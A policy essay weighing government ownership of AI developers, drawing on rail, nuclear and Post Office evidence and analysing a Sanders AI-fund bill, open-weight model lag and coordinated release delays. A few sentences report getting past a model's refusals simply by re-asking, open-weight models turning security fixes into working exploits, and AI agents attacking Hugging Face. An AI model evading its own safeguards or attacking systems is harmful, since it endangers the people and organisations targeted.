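Britain's government split its national railway, British Rail, into about 100 organisations and privatised it from 1994. Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, studied almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accidents were already falling under British Rail, so he compared the private railway's record with a continuation of that trend. Every category had fewer accidents than the trend predicted. Only the number of deaths in collisions and derailments was higher than predicted, because a single crash at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31 people.

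Evans estimated that about 150 people survived who would have died if the old trend had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007). The railway writer Christian Wolmar replied that privatisation had contributed to crashes such as the one at Hatfield in 2000, where a cracked rail broke under a train. Both could be right, because splitting up the railway may have let warnings get lost between the company that owned the track and the contractors who repaired it, even as other kinds of accident became rarer.

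Evans had to assume that British Rail would have kept improving at its old pace, which cannot be checked. The government was also changing the safety rules at the time, and in 1999 it required operators to install equipment that automatically stops trains at danger signals. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which Evans also wrote, covered six countries or groups of countries. It found few studies and no evidence that restructuring had harmed safety, but noted that governments had generally put much more money into safety regulation. The results therefore apply to private ownership under stronger supervision, and privatisation without that supervision might have been less safe.

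American nuclear power offers a cleaner test of how profit pressure affects safety, though not of how public ownership does. Around 2000, utilities, most of them private, sold about half the country's reactors to companies that competed on the open electricity market. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners earned more if they sold more power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes over the same period at those the utilities kept. This comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to all reactors at once.

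The sold reactors became safer, as measured by unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, even though they produced more electricity. Hausman thinks the new owners took more care because a reactor that shuts down for safety reasons earns nothing. She says this incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without one, a company that pays only part of the cost of a catastrophe would take too much risk.

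The improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their criticisms. The cautious conclusion is that profit pressure did not visibly make these reactors less safe. Most of the reactors in the comparison, whether sold or not, had private owners throughout, so the study provides little evidence about how public owners run reactors.

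### What separated the good cases from the bad ones

In most of the cases where safety held up or an abuse came to light, an outside body with no stake in the profits could stop the work. That was true of American reactors and British trains, and of TEPCO's plants once Japan had a new nuclear regulator. American regulators also forced Volkswagen to confess. But General Motors' regulator had crash reports and legal powers for years and still missed the defect, so an independent regulator also needs enough skill to understand the information it receives.

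It is harder to judge what an owner with an explicit duty to safety could do, because neither the US Treasury nor Lower Saxony had such a duty, and the Japanese state had several other aims. The nearest test may be the American military's nuclear work, where the government was both the owner and largely its own inspector. The Navy gives one office responsibility for its ships' reactors, from design to crew training, and reports thousands of reactor-years without a reactor accident. At Hanford, in Washington state, the government's priority for decades was making plutonium for bombs, and it left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which leaked. The owner's purpose probably mattered a great deal, although naval crews also have reason to be careful because they live close to the reactors.

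Senator Sanders's fund would fall between these two. Its commissioners would have a legal duty to public safety, which the Treasury never had at GM, but they would also have to keep the companies solvent and deliver a payout. Those financial pressures closely resemble the Japanese government's position at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. GM, Volkswagen and TEPCO therefore count against the idea that a public stake alone will make a company safe. They are much weaker evidence about a fund whose directors have safety as their main job, staff who know what to look for, and a budget that does not depend on the next release.

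The privatisation studies are an equally weak argument for leaving AI developers in private hands. A reactor's owner loses revenue as soon as it breaks down, whereas an AI developer can profit from a risky model for months while other people bear the danger. No American agency has standing authority over new models comparable to the nuclear regulator's authority over reactors. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 were a one-off use of a law written for other purposes.

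Outsiders would also struggle to measure how public ownership affected safety. Evans could compare the private railway with 27 years of accidents under British Rail. Frontier AI has no such baseline, and the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on what the companies notice and report. If a public fund took over a developer and ordered its staff to report every problem, the count would probably rise in the first year, even if the models had become safer.

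## Who holds a government to account when it acts as a shareholder?

A public fund that controlled a developer would sometimes make mistakes, such as holding back a harmless model or keeping quiet about a dangerous one. People outside the fund would need a way to find out and object. The law gives them several ways to do that when a government regulates, but far fewer when it votes its shares.

### One delay, ordered two ways

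No American agency has a standing power to order an AI developer to delay a release by three months for more testing. If Congress gave an agency that power, the agency would have to show that its statute covered the order, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024, judges decide for themselves what such a statute means. The agency would normally have to notify the developer, hear its reply and give reasons. It probably wouldn't have to consult the public, as it would before making a general rule, because the order would concern a single company. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order immediately, and the judges would assess the reasons the agency gave at the time, not reasons its lawyers offered later. Journalists could request the agency's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency could withhold trade secrets.

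Suppose a public fund controls a developer's board. A commissioner telephones one of the fund's directors, who proposes delaying a model's release at the next meeting, and the board approves it. The delay needs no specific statutory authority, because scheduling releases is part of running a company. The minutes might record only that the board discussed the timetable, and customers might hear only that testing continues. A hospital that was waiting for the model generally couldn't sue.

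The Freedom of Information Act would probably cover the commissioner's emails. It also covers "government controlled" corporations, but courts deciding whether a body fits that phrase have usually looked for government supervision of its daily work, so the Act might not cover a developer half owned by the government.

Regulators don't always face the full set of checks either. The government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, and Congress exempted most decisions under the main export control law from the usual rules on consultation and judicial review. Even under the usual rules, a three-month delay would often end before a court reached a final judgment, but the next company to receive such an order could still use the written reasons.

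### The Post Office and its only shareholder

Britain's Post Office shows that a government can own all of a company and still learn little about what it does. Self-employed postmasters run many of its branches. From 1999 they had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office itself prosecuted many postmasters. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted, and some went to prison.

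Ministers had already said they would stay out of disputes like those over the wrongful accusations against postmasters. The Department for Business and Trade (2024), which holds the state's shares, describes their statements in its closing submission to the public inquiry. In December 1998 the responsible minister, Peter Mandelson, told Parliament that the government would restrict itself to the strategic level. Seven months later another minister, Kim Howells, said that with some 18,000 branches it would be inappropriate for ministers to become involved in disputes about individual offices.

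The department still defends the principle. It argues that ministers rarely know how to run a business and might be tempted to make decisions for party reasons. They also risk becoming "shadow directors", people who direct a company from outside and so take on a director's legal liabilities. All these reasons would apply to a government that owned an AI developer.

In 2012 an official from the Shareholder Executive, the government's team of corporate finance specialists, joined the Post Office's board to monitor the company and report back to the government as shareholder. The Shareholder Executive became UK Government Investments in 2016. The department lists five occasions between 2014 and 2019 when the government could and arguably should have done more. On most of them, someone in the reporting chain had important information that ministers lacked.

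In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of investigators that the Post Office had hired, reported that it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with Horizon. This finding was provisional and based on four cases, but the Post Office claimed that independent reports had confirmed Horizon's reliability. The shareholder's officials repeated this claim to ministers without checking it against the reports.

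In early 2015 the Post Office decided to dismiss Second Sight. Officials drafted a paper to ask the minister, Jo Swinson, to approve the changes, but one of the officials, Richard Callard, amended it to ask her only to "note" them. The final version didn't mention that Second Sight would be dismissed. Swinson later wondered whether the officials were representing the government on the Post Office's board or representing the board in government.

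In 2016 the barrister Jonathan Swift gave Tim Parker, the Post Office's chairman, a critical report on the prosecutions. Parker didn't show it to his board or to the department. He told the inquiry that the company's chief lawyer had advised against sharing it, either because it was legally privileged or because somebody might obtain it through a freedom of information request. Freedom of information law, which is meant to open public bodies to scrutiny, may therefore have helped keep the report from the government, the company's owner.

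In March 2019, after a High Court judge ruled against the Post Office in a case brought by postmasters, the company wanted to ask him to step down from the case. Two ministers thought this was a terrible idea and told Tom Cooper, who represented the government as shareholder on the board. On legal advice, Cooper joined some of the board's discussion but left before the decision, and the company went ahead. The state owned every share and could have dismissed the directors, but it had no quick way to stop a single decision. Kelly Tolhurst, the minister who answered to Parliament for the Post Office, told the inquiry that she had lacked the power to prevent it. A public fund's director on an AI developer's board might likewise have to leave the room if the developer sued the government over a restriction on its model.

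UK Government Investments (2024) admits that it was too incurious and too ready to believe the company, but denies that any of its staff concealed defects. It says that a shareholder's view of risk depends on what the company reports, so a problem that the managers and the board have missed is very hard for the shareholder to catch. This fairly describes how the layers of oversight worked, but it is also a reason not to count on adding more. Suppose each of three overseers would spot a false report half the time. If they investigate separately, all three miss it one time in eight, but if the second and third see only what the first passes on and have no other way to test it, all three miss it half the time.

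The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its own findings on government oversight. Volume 1 of its report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. It found that senior staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes were some months away and would appear together. By mid-November 2026 the inquiry's website still offered only Volume 1.

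For now, the best evidence on oversight comes from two bodies that had reason to protect themselves, so their admissions are more convincing than their defences of their own conduct. The department says that nobody in government could properly have been expected to challenge the Post Office further until mid-2014, but the press began reporting Horizon's faults in 2009, and a minister met Alan Bates, the postmasters' leading campaigner, in 2010.

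The postmasters eventually exposed the scandal by suing. The judge found that the Post Office had seemed determined to make the case as difficult and expensive as it could, but the postmasters had a contract with the company and knew they had lost money. People put at risk by an AI model would usually have no contract with its developer and might never learn that anyone had considered a delay.

### Separating the owner from the regulator

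The Post Office's owner was not its main regulator, but a government that owns an AI developer could easily be both. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles. He would put any AI shares in a ring-fenced fund, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and cap or suspend the fund's votes.

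The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives similar advice in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, revised in 2024. It tells governments to separate ownership clearly from other functions that affect a state-owned company, especially market regulation. It also recommends giving the ownership role to a single body, or at least coordinating it centrally, and making that body answer to parliament. The state should set the company's broad objectives in public and then leave the board to run it.

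Norway follows much of this advice at Equinor, the oil and gas company in which the state holds 67 percent. The trade and industry ministry manages the shares, the energy ministry awards drilling licences, and a safety regulator inspects the platforms. Until the end of 2021, one ministry held the shares and awarded the licences. The auditor general, who reports to parliament, also checks how ministers manage the state's companies, so somebody outside the government examines the owner as well as the company.

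Norway's safety regulator has been willing to criticise Equinor, which is majority-owned by the state. After a 2020 fire at the company's gas plant near Hammerfest, the regulator found serious breaches of the safety rules, although the state stood to bear part of the cost of fixing them. The ministry that manages the state's shares has been more reserved. It does not put its own officials on the board, and in recent years it has voted against shareholder proposals to change Equinor's climate strategy, which it regards as the board's job.

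Separation deals with the conflict of interest by moving safety decisions to the regulator. But a fund that took control of a developer to set its testing rules would be doing what Norway's ownership ministry avoids. The OECD allows governments to give companies public goals if the goals are disclosed, so a fund could publish a general policy, such as requiring outside testing before every release, and leave individual releases to the board. This would put the fund's reasons on record before any dispute, but the fund would give up much of an owner's ability to respond to surprises.

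In the United States, separation would be weaker because the President appoints the heads of most of the agencies involved. The Sanders bill would put its commission in the Treasury, which doesn't regulate AI models. But the commission would have to consult the Secretary of Labor on managing the fund, and the Labor Department enforces employment law against the same companies.

### Would a developer become part of the government?

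The US Constitution limits what the government may do to people, but generally not what private companies may do. The leading case on government-controlled companies is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision. Michael Lebron, an artist, wanted to put up a billboard in New York's Penn Station attacking the Coors brewing family for its support of right-wing causes. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused because it didn't allow political advertising there. Lebron argued that the refusal violated his right to free speech.

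Congress had declared in Amtrak's founding law that the railway was not a government agency, but the Court held that Congress could not settle the constitutional question this way. It ruled that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by special law to pursue public goals and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Amtrak met this test, but Lebron later lost his case because a lower court found the advertising policy constitutional.

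Most frontier AI developers would fail the first part of the test because private founders set them up under ordinary state law. Under the Sanders bill, the fund's control would also depend on share classes and turnout, so it might never have a guaranteed right to choose most of the directors. Courts have declined to treat the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as government actors, even while a federal agency has run them, because that control was meant to be temporary. If Congress created a new public AI company and gave the President the right to choose its board, the case would look much more like Amtrak's.

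The constitutional limits would still apply to the fund. A commission that told its directors to delay a model would be acting for the government, even if the company remained private. A customer who objected would have to prove that the instruction existed, which is hard if it was given by telephone.

### Who can sue over the government's shares?

A government's power to take shares can also be doubtful, and the main American case on it did not settle the question. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion and required AIG to hand over almost 80 percent of its equity. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued for tens of billions of dollars.

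In *Starr International v. United States*, the trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve's power to lend did not allow it to take equity in the borrower, AIG. He awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, leaving its shareholders with nothing. In 2017 an appeals court set aside the ruling on the equity. It held that any claim belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders, and AIG's board had already decided not to sue.

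A government that still controls a company could influence the directors who decide whether to sue it. AIG's board made that decision in January 2013, a month after the government sold its last shares, so the directors were not protecting a current owner. The board of an AI developer still under government control might be less free.

The recent American stakes in chip makers, mining companies and other firms raise the same question. Mint reports that many of the deals are bespoke combinations of shares, loans and supply agreements. The legal authority for the deals may stay untested. The government bought its Intel shares with money from a subsidy programme, and the law behind that programme doesn't expressly mention buying shares. But Intel agreed to the deal and has little reason to sue an important source of support. After *Starr*, its shareholders would struggle to sue in its place.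 A developer that gave the government 5 percent of its shares could be in a similar position, even if it had felt unable to refuse.

The Sanders bill would at least settle who authorised the government's stake, because Congress would have voted for it. The companies would probably challenge it on other grounds, arguing that a tax payable only in their own new shares takes property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

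### How much would the Sanders bill reveal?

The bill's two main reporting duties would reveal little about safety, since few safety decisions reach a shareholder vote and the annual report on directors' activity must leave out material non-public information. According to the U.S. Senate text, the quarterly record of votes would also list each matter and how the commission voted, but not why. An outsider could see that the fund had voted against a director, but not whether it did so because he had rushed a release or resisted a foolish order.

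Confidentiality is a good reason to delay disclosure, but not to rule it out. News that a developer had postponed a model's release might move its share price today but be useless to traders a year after the launch. The bill could require the commission to publish its instructions and reasons once the information was no longer sensitive. As drafted, it sets no date for revisiting what earlier reports left out.

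The shield that protects the fund's directors from lawsuits for putting the bill's goals first is more troubling. Minority shareholders are best placed to take a board to court, and the shield would remove their strongest argument, that the directors sacrificed the company's interests. Although it would not protect a director who took a bribe, a director who delayed a model for political reasons could claim to have been protecting the public, and someone would have to prove otherwise.

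The shield doesn't mention the commission, which would be a federal body, so a court might review the commission's instructions as it would another agency's decisions. But with five unranked goals, a judge would have little basis for judging an instruction and might leave the choice to the commissioners, whom the President could remove only for cause.

The commission also may not vote its shares in two competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If it used its votes to make two rivals delay similar models together, a shareholder might have a case, even though safety could require such a joint delay.

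Congress would have some control through confirmation hearings, but less through the budget, because the commission would pay its costs from the fund's own assets and income. Commissioners would have to give up any shares in AI companies and wait five years after leaving before working for one. These rules would guard against corruption but do less about the inattention that let the Horizon scandal continue.

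Under the bill, seven commissioners would oversee directors at every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics, so the commissioners would have little attention to give each one. The British department blamed some of its failures on a similar shortage of attention, noting that about a hundred ministers share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies.

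### Private owners answer to fewer people

Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that private owners are accountable to even fewer people. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to read the emails of Anthropic's founders. Mark Zuckerberg needed no Senate confirmation to control Meta, and voters can't replace him. If he decides to release a model early, he doesn't have to explain himself to anyone who owns no shares in the company.

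The Post Office case partly supports them. The Department for Business and Trade says that eight secretaries of state and eleven other ministers gave their accounts to the inquiry. Williams set a deadline for a written reply to the recommendations in Volume 1, and the department met it with its *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). Lloyd reports that more than £1.7 billion had gone to 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026. Private shareholders could have let the company go bankrupt, since they normally lose no more than they invested.

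A regulator can force a private owner to explain itself, so public ownership adds to accountability only if the regulator stays just as independent when the government is a shareholder.

The public money came from taxpayers rather than from the people who had misled ministers. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported in 2026 that police had interviewed only 13 of 53 people of interest. Police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that without more staff the work could take up to five years longer. They were asking for money for the extra staff from the Home Office, which is part of the same government that owns the Post Office.

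## What about the developers the fund does not own?

Even a fund that answered fully to the public could govern only the companies it owned. If it made them hold back a dangerous capability, people could still get it from an outside developer as soon as one caught up. The value of the fund's caution therefore depends on who the outside developers are and how far behind they are.

### Who would escape the Sanders bill

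Few large American companies would avoid the tax. According to the U.S. Senate text, it applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or "AI services". Anthropic takes in that much in less than two days. Related companies count as one, so a developer couldn't split itself up to stay under the limit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* points out that Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell would owe the tax too. Businesses that buy more than roughly $30 million of these products a year would have to name their suppliers to the tax authorities, which would help the Treasury find companies that had exceeded the limit.

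A start-up with no sales would owe the fund no shares, however powerful the model it was training. When Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he said it would sell no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Under that plan, the fund would get its shares only after the company had made its most important release decision.

The limit also gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose a start-up worth $4 billion expects receipts of $190 million this year. If it sells another $11 million of services, its owners lose half the company, or $2 billion, so they would do better to turn those customers away.

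"AI services" covers only models trained with at least $10^{25}$ computing operations. The Treasury would adjust that figure every year as training methods improved, which would be necessary because newer models can be more capable with less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Kimi K2.5, little more than half the limit. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, so it would count, but it scores 126 on Epoch's index of general capability and Kimi K2.5 scores 148. An American start-up as efficient as Moonshot could therefore sell a much better model than GPT-4 without selling "AI services", unless the Treasury had cut the limit by almost half.

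The bill applies to "any corporation or partnership" and doesn't exempt foreign ones, but Congress can't make a company in Hangzhou issue shares to the US Treasury. In practice, the government could enforce the tax only against companies with enough business or property at stake in the United States.

An American developer couldn't escape simply by moving its legal home. If a foreign company took over substantially all of the developer's property, the tax authorities would treat the buyer as American if the developer's former shareholders owned more than half of it. They would also do so if managers still ran the buyer mainly from the United States, with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt. A new company that former employees set up in London or Abu Dhabi would most likely be exempt too, because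 it would have taken over none of the developer's property.

AI divisions inside larger firms need different treatment, since a fund would otherwise have to own half of Alphabet to control Google's models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would have to make each company separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The new AI company could not share directors with its old parent or run joint ventures with it. By comparison, AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982. Google has built its models into its search engine and its phones, so it isn't obvious where its AI business ends. A separated laboratory would also lose the advertising income that now pays for training its models.

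One condition in the bill could cause problems well beyond Google. No company engaged in any other business may "hold" an AI company, but the bill doesn't define "hold." If it means owning any shares, Amazon would have to sell its 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic, and asset managers might have to sell theirs too. If it means control, Amazon could keep its stake.

### How far behind the outsiders are

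Epoch AI measures an outsider's lag by finding when the leaders first did as well as the outsider's best model. In May 2026 it put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives about three months in October 2025. But the lag varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight model at cyberattacks and defence, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the closed models by six to seven months.

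Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, though they also keep some models closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, however, describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. The findings differ partly because Epoch measured the gap in months and Stanford measured it in scores, and a small gap in scores can still take months to close. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which Epoch's index doesn't show.

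*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at cyber skills. It compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. In those tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

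AISI cautions that it doesn't know whether open-weight developers will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's range, which may mean that open-weight developers found the jump hard to match, although the two organisations use different tests.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face fought off OpenAI's agents in July with help from GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

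### What a six-month delay would buy

Suppose the fund's companies develop a dangerous capability in January and hold it back for six months. If outside developers are four months behind, one of them releases it in May. The world then gets four extra months before release instead of six, and from May to July the only available version comes from developers the fund can't influence. If the outside developers are seven months behind, the full six-month delay holds.

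This assumes that the outsiders carry on at the same pace, but some of their progress depends on the leaders. They can train their models on the answers of better ones, a method called distillation, and they can't do that with a model nobody has released. Anthropic has asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison notes. Let $D$ be the length of the delay, $L$ the outsiders' normal lag, and $k$ the time they lose for each month that the leaders wait. The world then gains

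$$\min(D,\; L + kD)$$

The table shows the gain in months if outsiders do not slow down ($k=0$) and if they lose about a week for every month of delay ($k=\tfrac14$).

| Outsiders' lag | 6-month delay, outsiders carry on | 6-month delay, outsiders slow | 12-month delay, outsiders carry on | 12-month delay, outsiders slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 months | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 7 |
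| 7 months | 6 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 14 months | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

When the lag is short, doubling the delay gains nothing unless the outsiders slow down too. Nobody has measured $k$, and it could be negative, because rivals might use a pause to raise money and hire the leaders' frustrated staff. If rivals sped up by a week for every month of delay, a six-month delay would gain only two and a half months.

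Governments have given little sign that they would slow down if others did. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

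Whether the fund delays releases or training also matters. A company that holds back a release but continues training keeps its lead in private. If a company with a four-month lead stops training for four months while outsiders continue, it loses that lead, and the next delay achieves nothing. This is a reason to delay releases rather than training, but an unreleased model can also do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

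Even a delay that outsiders cut short helps if people use the time. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. During those four months, the fund could have its companies give a new model only to hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software.

### Slowing together

A developer that holds back alone has much less than four months, because its nearest rivals are other leading American developers. Anthropic released a competing model on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If the nearest rival is two weeks behind, a six-month delay by one company gives the world only two extra weeks.

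Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two developers could each earn $10 billion from releasing a risky model now, or $8 billion if both waited for more testing. If only one waits, it earns $3 billion and its rival earns $14 billion. Each early release also carries a risk of an accident that would cost both companies an average of $2 billion, through lost customers and emergency restrictions. After that cost, in billions of dollars, the companies earn:

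| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 8, B 8 | A 1, B 12 |
| **A releases** | A 12, B 1 | A 6, B 6 |

A and B each earn more by releasing, whatever the other does. So both release and earn 6, although both would have earned 8 by waiting. A fund that owned half of each company would receive 8 if both waited, 6 if both released and 6.5 if only one released. It would therefore want both to wait, even before counting any harm to the public. If the fund controlled every leading American developer, the nearest competitor would be an outsider four to seven months behind, instead of a rival two weeks behind.

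On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 had signed by the time Willison wrote about it. The signatories said that competition pressed each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, so that it could be slowed later. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter didn't call for a change of pace now.

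In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators in the companies, followed by coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then global agreements that include China.

A private agreement among competing developers to hold back products could break antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and argue for structuring safety talks differently. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that the plan would protect established companies from newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that the man proposing to slow it runs the leading company.

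A public fund would partly answer Karpf's objection, since commissioners with no shares in AI companies would choose the pace. It would do less about the cartel, because an owner of two competitors also gains when both charge more or spend less on improving their products, and could call this caution.

### The ban on coordinating competitors

Sanders's bill tries to prevent this. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies "in any manner that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," how they compete. Release timing is one of the main ways developers compete, so an instruction to OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back similar models until March would almost certainly break the rule. The bill makes no exception for safety, although public safety is one of the commission's five goals.

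Without this clause, the commission might have been exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law doesn't apply to the US Postal Service, because it is part of the federal government. The commission would also be part of the federal government, as part of the Treasury. The companies could still face lawsuits if they made an agreement with each other.

The American Action Forum has the opposite worry, that the clause would fail to stop coordination. Its claim that common ownership is generally illegal overstates the law, since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The Clayton Act forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, but the fund could send a different person to each board. The think tank argues more convincingly that these directors would all have the same legal goals, so they might vote alike without being told to.

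If both readings are right, the clause has a perverse effect. If the commission openly ordered a joint delay and gave its reasons, it would leave the evidence needed to strike the delay down. Directors who each reached the same decision separately might produce the same delay, and it would be hard to prove that the commission had caused it.

The commission would take less risk if it asked every company to pass the same test before a release. Each company could still release as soon as it passed, and would compete to pass first. This would raise standards, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the letter, because no company would have to wait for another. A more basic obstacle is that the bill's division of share classes could leave the fund without a majority on the board of either OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies that most need to slow down together.

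### What rules reach and what they miss

A regulator can slow competitors together without owning any of them. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in the summer of 2026 also halted a second model, Mythos 5, for several weeks. When officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, OpenAI had to postpone its general release and offer limited access in tiers, according to Fortune (2026). Because the government treated similar models alike, neither company could benefit for long from the other's restriction. Amodei thinks regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it covers companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

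Rules can also bind foreign companies. The EU's AI Act covers those that sell in its market, and New York's new law applies wherever a developer has its headquarters. But neither law reaches a Chinese company that trains a model and uses it only at home. If the company publishes the model's parameters, a regulator can punish companies that distribute them but can't retrieve the copies. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary review of new models doesn't cover open-weight ones. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is the same as the one in Sanders's bill, so it would miss efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 unless the Commission designated them individually.

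Governments can try to lengthen the lag. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on AI chip exports, which would make it harder for outsiders to train large models. If those limits stretched a four-month lag to seven, a six-month delay would gain two more months. Public ownership could discourage these limits, because the Sanders fund would hold half of Nvidia and lose income on every chip the company couldn't sell abroad.

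Unlike most regulators, an owner can stop the publication of an open-weight model before it becomes irreversible. American companies publish some of these models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4. A director could ask the board to keep the next one closed, while a regulator with no power to approve releases might act only after thousands of people had downloaded it. Keeping it closed would do little good as long as Chinese developers publish better models. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out four months later, scores 146. Keeping the American model closed would have sent many of its users to the Chinese one.

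## When does safety oversight turn into political direction?

An owner who can keep a developer's model off the market can also use that power for purposes that have nothing to do with the model. A safety order is one that the model's risk to the public can justify, such as holding back a system that would help criminals break into hospital networks. Political direction serves the government's other aims, such as protecting jobs in one state, getting a model for the army on better terms, or punishing a company whose chief executive has criticised the president. Some of these aims are legitimate, and voters may have elected the government to pursue them. But if Congress gave a fund voting rights to protect the public from dangerous models, using them for anything else would exceed what Congress had agreed to.

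A veto gives its holder the same leverage whatever the reason for using it, and the holder may not have to use it. Suppose the government can block a developer from releasing a model, and each month of delay would cost the company $1 billion. If officials could plausibly draw out the decision for three months, the company would accept almost any demand that cost it less than $3 billion, including one about a different product. The release would then go ahead on time, with no veto on record.

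Outsiders can ask whether the government would withdraw an order once the company had fixed the danger, and whether it would give the same order to a rival with an equally capable model. Political direction usually fails at least one of these tests. The tests are not conclusive, because officials can describe almost any demand as a matter of national security.

### China's one percent

Since 2015 the Chinese state has bought small stakes in private media and internet companies, usually 1 percent of a company's most important Chinese subsidiary. These stakes are known in China as special management shares. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times report, describes one such purchase at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April 2021 three state groups, including a fund connected to the internet regulator, paid 2 million yuan (about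 €275,000) for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. That price would value the whole unit at about €27 million, although it held the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, so the state was plainly paying for the rights that came with the shares rather than for the profits.

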